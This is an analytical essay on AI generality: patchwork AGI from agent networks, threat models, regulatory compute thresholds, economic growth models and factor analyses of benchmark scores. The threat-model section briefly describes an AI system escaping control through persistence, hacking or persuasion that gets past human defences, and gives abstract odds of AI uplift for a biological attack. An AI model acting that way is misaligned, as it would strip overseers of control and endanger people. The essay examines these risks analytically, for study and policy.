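In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind are less reassured by the idea of many limited systems. They warn that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the revenue figures and a fourth write code to analyse the trends,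 then combines the results.

Some invented numbers show how much the network can add. Say the report has four stages, and each agent succeeds 90% of the time at its own stage but only 20% of the time at any other. An agent working alone succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.7%

while the four together succeed with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would not discover that the network existed or that it usually delivered the report. But the network depends heavily on coordination, and its success rate drops to about 34% if each of the three handovers between stages works only 80% of the time.

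Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to push in this direction. Frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and specialised agents may stay slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces better software for dividing up work. It might not need a central coordinator, because agents could buy skills from one another. People could fill remaining gaps by doing narrow physical jobs for a network that sets its own objectives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems across many subjects that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

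This is a serious objection to judging danger by a single model's score, but a less serious one to the view that general capability matters. The paper mentions that the agents may all be copies of one base model, which would make it easier for them to coordinate. The "specialists" would then differ only in their tools and instructions, and the base model's general capability would still limit how well they could do. Whatever divides an unfamiliar problem into suitable parts also has to understand something about all of them. A network of narrow models that ran a company would be much better evidence that danger doesn't require any general model.

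### What each threat requires

Loss of control is the danger most closely connected with breadth, for the reasons MIRI gives. The system would also need persistence, and enough skill in fields such as hacking or persuasion to get past human defences. How many people can use the system hardly matters, since one copy could be enough.

A cyberattack can begin with expertise in a single field. WannaCry, a malicious program that contained no AI, infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 150 countries in May 2017. It stopped spreading after a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before it ran. WannaCry could not detect what had happened and try something else. A broad AI system might have done so, and could also choose targets, write convincing emails and respond to the defenders. These are clearly different skills, and tests are needed to determine whether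 current models have them. Wide access to AI also adds to the number of attackers.

How much an AI model's breadth matters for a biological attack depends on the attacker. In another example with invented numbers, an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed. An expert has a 90% chance of success at four of them but only a 5% chance at designing the organism. A beginner has a 20% chance at every step. A specialised model raises the chance of success at design to 90% for anyone, while a general assistant raises the chance at every step to at least 50%.

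| Attacker | Without AI | With the specialised model | With the general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.3% | 59% | 33% |
| Beginner | 0.03% | 0.14% | 3.1% |

The specialised model helps the expert more than the general assistant does, because the expert can already do everything else. It does little for the beginner, who fails at the other steps. The general assistant makes the beginner roughly a hundred times more likely to succeed, and there are far more beginners than experts. A specialised model therefore raises the danger from a few skilled people, while a widely available general assistant lets more people attempt an attack. In practice, the steps are not independent, and some require practice with laboratory equipment that no conversation can replace. Accounting for these limits would lower the beginner's estimated chances most.

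Mass persuasion depends mostly on reach. A message that persuades one in a thousand people in an audience of 100 million changes 100,000 minds, far more than the 500 changed by a speaker who persuades half of an audience of 1,000. The narrow systems that choose what people see in their news feeds already have that reach. Breadth matters more for persuasion by conversation, because a system that can talk about anything can find out what moves a particular person. A general model with hundreds of millions of users has both reach and breadth.

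Concentration of power is different because limited access can make it worse. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that the danger comes from a few companies controlling a technology that nearly all mental work depends on. The industrial revolution automated a limited number of physical tasks, and displaced workers could move to jobs that needed more thought. A general AI would compete for those jobs too. Its owners could absorb other industries, or damage a company or even a country by refusing it access. A narrow system can't easily give anyone this much leverage, because a firm that owned the best translation software would still need to buy everything else.

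Carvalho adds that elites have historically depended on other people's work, which gave them a reason to accept public education and other reforms. If machines did the work and the fighting, that reason would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one country could keep a decisive lead, because hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build AI and the knowledge spreads quickly. This is a good reply to the fear of a monopoly, and Carvalho agrees that a monopoly would depend on how hard it is for rivals to catch up. But it doesn't address the loss of mutual dependence between elites and everyone else, which could happen even with a hundred competing AI suppliers.

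A policy can therefore reduce one danger while increasing another. Restricting a powerful general model to a few trusted companies keeps it away from beginners who want to kill people, but it also gives those companies the control that Carvalho fears. Releasing the model's weights denies the companies that control but makes the model available to those beginners.

### How laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model qualifies if developers used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model above that threshold can still fall outside the definition if it only performs a narrow task, such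 as transcribing speech.

The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, although developers can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and it can consider benchmark results and the number of users. Wide access can therefore count toward designation, but only for models that are already general. Developers of designated models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining these developers.

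In the United States, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 allowed for danger from specialized models. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it covers only models with broad training data and general outputs, and has no lower threshold for biology.

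Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA, shows the effect. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each unit of data. With 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion units of DNA, that gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

This is 22 times the biological threshold in Biden's order, but well below every other threshold for the most dangerous models. The table applies the rules to Evo 2 and three hypothetical cases.

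| Model | EU presumption of systemic risk | Biden's order, until January 2025 | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General model, 3 × 10^25 operations | Yes | No | No |
| Evo 2, 2.2 × 10^24 operations | No | Yes | No |
| General model, 5 × 10^24 operations, fine-tuned for hacking | No | No | No |

The European presumption would not cover Evo 2 even if the model were ten times larger, because it does not do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. It regulates specialised systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, but those rules depend on a system's intended use, and developers do not sell biology models for making weapons. The biological threshold in Biden's order would not have covered a language model that learned biology from textbooks and papers, because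 it applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The fine-tuned hacking model is harder to regulate, because very little further training can add expertise in one field. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A hacking group could use 1%, so the rules for model developers would not apply to it, though its attacks would still be crimes.

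Thresholds based on computation also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 98 in five years, so an ability that took 10^25 operations to train would then take about 10^23. Legislators still chose computation because developers can measure it before a training run ends, and they have no similarly direct way to measure generality.

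A threshold applied to one model at a time also misses the networks that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which every agent could be below it. Aguirre would go further than existing laws by capping the total computation behind any output at 10^27 operations and limiting how fast a whole system of connected models can run. This would restrict large networks, but not small ones with dangerous skills. Aguirre makes an exception to his theory for those. He thinks an expert virology system should probably face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive.

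## Economic theory of how much added intelligence is worth

A single copy of an AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but a large economic effect requires changes in millions of workplaces, and nearly all of them need more than intelligence. A bakery with a brilliant AI manager still needs ovens, flour and someone to load the van. The value of a more intelligent manager depends on how well intelligence can make up for a shortage of everything else.

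### Output with one input held fixed

Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. If physical input P and intelligence I have equal weights, output is

Y = (0.5 × P^ρ + 0.5 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, producers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. Inputs are complements (like ovens and bakers) when σ is below 1 and substitutes (like butter and margarine) when it is above 1. In the table, the physical input stays at 1 and only intelligence increases.

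| Intelligence | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

When σ is 0.5, the first tenfold rise in intelligence adds 82% to output and the second adds 9%. Doubling the physical input after the second rise would nearly double output, to 3.9. When σ is 2, an intelligence of 100 would produce 25 units with no physical input at all. A bakery can't produce anything without physical inputs, but a whole economy can substitute intelligence for some of them, as when a video call replaces a flight.

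### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the formula to a whole economy. They divide work into an intelligence sector, which contains everything people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which contains the rest, including surgery and classroom teaching. AI replaces people easily within the intelligence sector, but the two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of 0.6. Extra intelligence therefore adds less and less to output, and eventually almost nothing, which they call intelligence saturation. In Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work wages jobs*, Kording gives the example of restacking books on a table. A cleverer person would probably finish sooner, but moving the books by hand takes a certain minimum time.

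Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity of 0.6 from an estimate of how well capital and labour substitute for each other in American manufacturing, because nobody has directly measured how well intelligence substitutes for physical output. In another of their simulations, the elasticity is 1.33 and saturation disappears.

Output can also grow a lot before it saturates. The physical sector has a weight of only 0.2 in their baseline, a value they chose to illustrate a possible path for wages. In the two-input example, that weight and an elasticity of 0.6 would let output grow about elevenfold before levelling off. Growth that large would transform the economy, so saturation alone doesn't show that AI's effect would be small.

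Some of their evidence comes from a study of gifted children that excluded two future Nobel laureates because their IQ scores were too low. This is weak evidence about AI, since it may only show that IQ tests miss some of what scientists need. Computers are a better comparison. They became cheaper very quickly, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth. But the computers of the 1990s were narrow tools that could take over only a small part of an office worker's job, and a more general system might add more to growth.

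The same elasticity affects wages. With a fixed stock of AI, baseline wages first rise as machines take over intelligence tasks, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides the economy into many tasks instead of two sectors. Every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. A task that machines do badly is a weak link, because it limits output however good they become at the others.

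Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by just under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

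The assumption that nothing else changes is a strong one, because displaced workers would look for other jobs. The third of GDP that Jones and Tonetti consider is half of everything employers pay workers. If the displaced workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of just under 20%. The higher figure is optimistic because it assumes that an accountant can immediately work as a nurse or bricklayer as well as the people already in those jobs.

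They attribute much of past growth to breadth. They estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (growth in output beyond what extra capital and labour explain) if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated and when. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss falls to 57%.

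Weak links are therefore an argument for generality as well as against expecting a sudden boom, because machines add a great deal of value by learning new kinds of task but little by getting better at tasks they already do.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting automation speed up the research that leads to further automation. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace typical of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even in this faster case, growth doesn't explode until machines have taken over practically all the weak links.

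Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to the importance that economists give to such bottlenecks. Forecasts also depend on when automation is expected to arrive. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects it sooner than the version discussed there assumes, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in that version's fastest scenario.

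Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and still bring forward the risks. An AI that is superhuman only at programming can't run an economy, but someone could use it to attack the financial system, and damage to one link can harm the whole chain.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, and they think the slowest step in putting AI to use is changing how people organise work. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan describes four stages: models gain abilities, companies turn these into products, early users experiment, and workplaces reorganise. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering.

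His main precedent is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, but this did not work well. Success took about 40 years because they had to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line and change how they trained and hired workers.

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software team's work, while the rest was deciding what to build and then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If writing and debugging took no time, a team could finish at most 1.5 times as much work. In medicine, clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, and a cleverer drug designer can't make patients respond sooner.

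Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that developers have to make AI useful one field at a time, even if the AI is general. Narayanan now goes further and says AI's economic potential is "not gated by capability", because existing models could transform the economy once people remove the other obstacles. He makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as self-improving AI.

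His conclusion is hard to accept in full because one of the obstacles he lists, reliability, is part of general capability as most employers would understand it. An agent that fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts is worse at its job than one that always succeeds. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Regulation and the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers are better examples of obstacles outside the model.

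### Automating many jobs or only research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work will matter more than faster science, which many leaders of AI companies expect to bring AI's greatest benefits. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or 20%, to research and development (R&D), and about half to more capital per worker. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Under assumptions much more favourable to R&D, the effect of labour is still twice as large.

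Erdil and Barnett also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The others required work such as preparing tissue samples, running equipment and directing long studies. By the time AI could do the whole job, it could probably do most other jobs too. They therefore predict that AI will displace workers in many industries before it takes over research.

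*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect AI research to be an exception. AI researchers have high salaries, their work tolerates many failed attempts, few regulations protect their jobs, and AI companies understand this work better than any other. Faster research into chips, hacking and weapons could also shift the balance of power between countries without adding much to growth.

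The historical share of R&D is a good guide to the value of a few more researchers. It is a weaker guide to the value of a thousand times as many, because research at that scale might contribute far more or run out of easy discoveries.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how AI research could take off without the rest of the economy. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output elsewhere. The efficiency of algorithms keeps accelerating, without extra people or computing power, if

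e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The term e₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, e₂ is the effect of narrow capabilities on that rate, and e₃ is the effect of better algorithms on narrow capabilities. For example, if e₁ is 0.2 and e₃ is 1, e₂ must exceed 0.8 to meet the condition. Broad capabilities do not appear in the condition, but they matter indirectly when revenue from ordinary customers pays for more chips and data.

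In a rough calibration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they see evidence that it has been rising.

AI research can have weak links of its own. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve, so efficiency would at most double. The two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5 has the same ceiling.

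### Systems that supply the missing input

All of these ceilings depend on something staying scarce, and a general system might supply it. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a system that raises intelligence a hundredfold but leaves the physical input at 1 produces an output of 1.98. A system that raises intelligence only tenfold, but runs enough robots to raise the physical input tenfold too, produces an output of 10. The second system produces more because it supplies both inputs, even though intelligence substitutes for physical work no better than before.

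Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, takes this idea to its limit. After AGI, he writes output as

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is AI computing power and robots. Adding L and M together means that machines can replace people perfectly, in physical work as well as in thinking. Land was the scarce input in farming societies and labour is the scarce input in industrial ones. In Korinek's AGI economy, factories can make more of whatever is scarce, so no fixed input holds back growth.

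This conclusion depends on his assumption that robots will be able to do all human physical work soon after AGI arrives. He thinks such robots are probably more than five years away, but expects AGI to design them if people haven't. Designing a robot mostly takes intelligence, but making hundreds of millions of them also takes mines, factories and electricity. Korinek's formula also leaves out land, which would still be scarce.

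*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) takes a position in between. In its model, either a person or an AI can operate any machine, including a robot, so physical work no longer requires people. But machines and the intelligence that directs them are complements, and even a clever operator produces very little without a machine.

By contrast, in an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines automate cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The delay is long because the example assumes both that computing power grows by about 22% a year and that physical work needs roughly ten million times as much of it as cognitive work does. If computing power doubled every year, physical automation would take about 27 years. If it grew 3.3-fold a year, a recent estimate for AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite,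 physical automation would take about 15 years, although chip factories could hardly keep up that pace for so long.

### Assumptions about physical work and how to test them

| Source | Who or what does physical work | What limits output |
|---|---|---|
| Kording and Marinescu | Mostly people, because robots improve slowly | Physical labour and equipment |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines, one task at a time, as they become cheaper than people | The tasks that people still do |
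| Epoch AI | AI eventually, as it learns a widening range of jobs | The tasks that AI can't yet do |
| *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* | Machines that people or AI can operate | The number of machines |
| Korinek | Robots, soon after AGI | No fixed input |
| AI as Normal Technology | No special assumption | Reorganisation, regulation and real-world testing |

GDP is a poor way to choose between these views. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, GDP looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not the economy will one day automate everything.

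A better indicator is the share of all income that pays for cognitive work, including both human salaries and spending on AI. In the two-input example, it starts at 50%. When intelligence reaches 100, the share falls to 1% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises to 91% if it is 2. AI companies' revenue alone can't distinguish these cases, because AI could take a growing part of a shrinking share. The indicator also works only if businesses use the new intelligence, because the share will barely move at either elasticity if they adopt it slowly.

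The cost of robots would help decide between Korinek's view and that of Kording and Marinescu. According to Kording and Marinescu, the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5% a year, while the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. If the cost of having a robot clean a hotel room began to fall almost as fast with each better general model, physical work would no longer be a fixed input.

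Researchers could test the slow-adoption argument by measuring the delay between the first model that can do a job and most firms using AI for it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this delay to stay long however good the models become. But unlike an electric motor, which could not help a factory owner redesign the factory, a general AI system might help a firm adopt it by learning the firm's software, retraining its staff and rewriting its procedures. If the delay became much shorter with each generation of models, that would be evidence that general capability was removing the obstacles to adoption.

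## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Economic models often treat intelligence as one quantity that can rise tenfold. Benchmark scores give some evidence about whether AI systems have such a quantity. If the systems that are best at mathematics also tend to be best at programming and chemistry, one number can summarise most of the differences between them. In 1904, Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's scores on very different mental tests, and he proposed that a general intelligence explains it.

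### From a table of scores to a general factor

The calculation starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test marked out of 100 doesn't count for more than one marked out of 10, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they fall exactly on a descending straight line.

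Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's variance is called its eigenvalue. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for K tests add up to K.

With two tests that have a positive correlation of r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. If r is 0.8, the first component accounts for 1.8 out of 2, or 90% of the variance. If r is 0, it still accounts for half, so even unrelated tests have a first component. When every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

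(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

which gets closer to r as the number of tests grows.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute ran this calculation on 19 language models with scores on each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first component accounts for about 90% of the variance and weights the benchmarks almost equally, so it is close to a simple average of the five rescaled scores.

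The eigenvalues also give an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

(4.50 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03)² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) ≈ 1.24

The result would be 1 if the first component had all the variance and 5 if all five components had equal amounts.

Small tables produce large components by chance, so analysts usually compare the eigenvalues with those from random data. In Horn's parallel analysis, a component counts only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from scrambled tables of the same size. In Krakauer's table, the first component's eigenvalue was 4.50, well above its threshold of 2.06, but the second's was only 0.35, well below its threshold of 1.48.

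### How large the general factor is

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac took the results of 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on all 12 tests were positively related, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor measures intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have absorbed from training.

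*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Its main sample has 96 entries with results on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. The first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance. Some entries are the same model at different effort settings, so there are fewer than 96 independent cases.

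Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models that took them. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a programming test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

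Epoch AI's Greg Burnham also ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, he reports that the first component accounts for only about half the variance, though all its weights are positive. His benchmarks were more varied than most, with tests of video, computer use and games, and he estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

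Burnham's second component was only borderline statistically significant. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or acts as an office worker, and negative weight to tests of video and very hard mathematics. Burnham interpreted it as skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had focused on agentic work, especially coding. A similar pattern is still visible in 2026, when Fable 5.1 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's software index but behind it on the mathematics index.

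| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

Not every study finds a single factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three across 29 models and 27 tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks best with two dimensions. But no study in this group found that scores in different fields are unrelated.

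### What the percentage depends on

The general factor's share describes a set of models and a set of tests together, and changing either can move it a long way. The spread of the models matters most, as it did in the earlier example about usefulness. In another invented example, a model's score on any test is its general capability plus a part specific to that test, which has a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is then

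variance of general capability / (variance of general capability + 1)

Benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the models being compared differ more in general capability. If each benchmark also has its own independent variance of 1, general capability might have a variance of 9 across models from the past six years, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among this month's leading models, the variance in general capability might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2, even though the tests and the way models solve them are the same. Epoch AI warns of this effect, since models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

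Zhu tried to control for release date by subtracting the part of each score that it predicts. The largest factor's share of the variance that tests have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. (These figures differ slightly from the 79.4% because they only count shared variance.) Better data and training methods arrive over time, so the part Zhu subtracted includes real progress. The remaining 60% shows that models that score well for their release date on one test tend to do so on others.

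Model size also explains part of the correlation between benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open-weight models on 19 reasoning tasks and suspected that the general factor was mostly a proxy for parameter count. Controlling for size cut the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. His preferred statistical model, which allows for size and for S-shaped score curves, has two factors that account for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one that accounts for 72%.

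This result is probably weaker evidence against a single general factor than it looks, because the allowance for size doesn't seem to have caused the split. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curves but no allowance for size, and it divided the variance almost identically, 41% to 37%. When he ran principal component analyses on the same tasks, leaving out one task at a time, the first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variance. The same scores can therefore yield either one dominant factor or two, depending on the method.

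The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the choice of tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that it explained 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. This is a higher share than in any of the broad studies, even though all the tasks are in one field. A high share therefore can't establish that an ability is broad, because the tests may all measure much the same thing.

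By contrast, results within a single benchmark can show many dimensions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents can fix faults in real software. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed which tasks each of 134 agents passed and found 7.9 effective dimensions. Luck on individual tasks adds dimensions that disappear when analysts average hundreds of tasks into one score, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that software repair requires eight separate abilities. *BenchScope* treats it as an upper limit that analysts should recalculate as new agents appear.

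*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a skill can't affect the correlations if no benchmark tests it, or if all models are equally good or bad at it. For instance, no model can taste food, so a tasting test would add nothing to the variance. A general factor that explains 90% of the variance explains 90% of how these models differ on these tests, and the tests may cover only a small part of what people would like a machine to do.

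A large general factor can still leave out useful information. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11, using either one factor or three. Three factors did better with the statistical methods that predicted best, but one factor did better with the other type of method. On the four work-related benchmarks, using three factors reduced the average squared error by only 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. These benchmarks also did not form a factor of their own, so Zhu found no separate ability for paid work that academic tests miss.

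### Whether the general factor is declining

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as AI companies began to specialise. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
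| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is plausible. Around 2023 the main developers all improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data, so the models got better at everything together. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, then improved more at hard mathematics and science than at recalling facts.

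But the 64% comes from only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would, on average, give the first component between half and two-thirds of the variance. Krakauer couldn't run Horn's test on so small a table, and in every table where he could, it supported one factor and rejected a second. He accepts that the two-factor pattern in the last period is only suggestive.

When he instead added models in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. The old, weak models stay in the table and keep the spread of scores wide, so this result doesn't rule out a decline. Removing the time trend lowers the share to 77% on five benchmarks and 81% on four. Those figures are a fairer estimate of the factor's size, but each covers the whole period, so neither can show a change within it.

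His best evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% on the five-benchmark set between the second period and the third, with seven models in each. Release dates can't explain much of that fall because each period is short, but saturation might. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach full marks they differ less in general capability, so test-specific differences make up more of the remaining variation. In the invented example above, reducing the variance of general capability from 9 to 3 would lower the correlation from 0.9 to 0.75 without any company specialising.

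Krakauer's other sign of specialisation is mostly a result of how he calculated it. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and he concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the first component is nearly a plain average, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to almost zero, and if one remainder is high, the others must be lower on average. With five tests of equal weight and equal remaining variance, the average correlation would have to be −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

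Some specialisation has probably taken place since 2023, but there is no good evidence that the general factor has shrunk to anything like 64% of the variance. In Zhu's data from July 2026, one of the newer and larger samples, the first component explained 79%. That figure isn't directly comparable with Krakauer's because the benchmarks were different.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works with missing scores

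An ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI to handle the missing scores. Its dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of a complete table.

The method links benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 88%. If both tests follow the standard S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, A is about 2 units below the hard test's difficulty and B is about 2 units above it. B is therefore about 4 units more capable than A, and its predicted score on the easy test is 98%.

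Real scores never fit exactly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The index's units are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues originally fixed the units with WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

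A single capability number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, this number accounts for 81% of the variance on average. It also predicts a model's time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. The capability number accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for a single benchmark.

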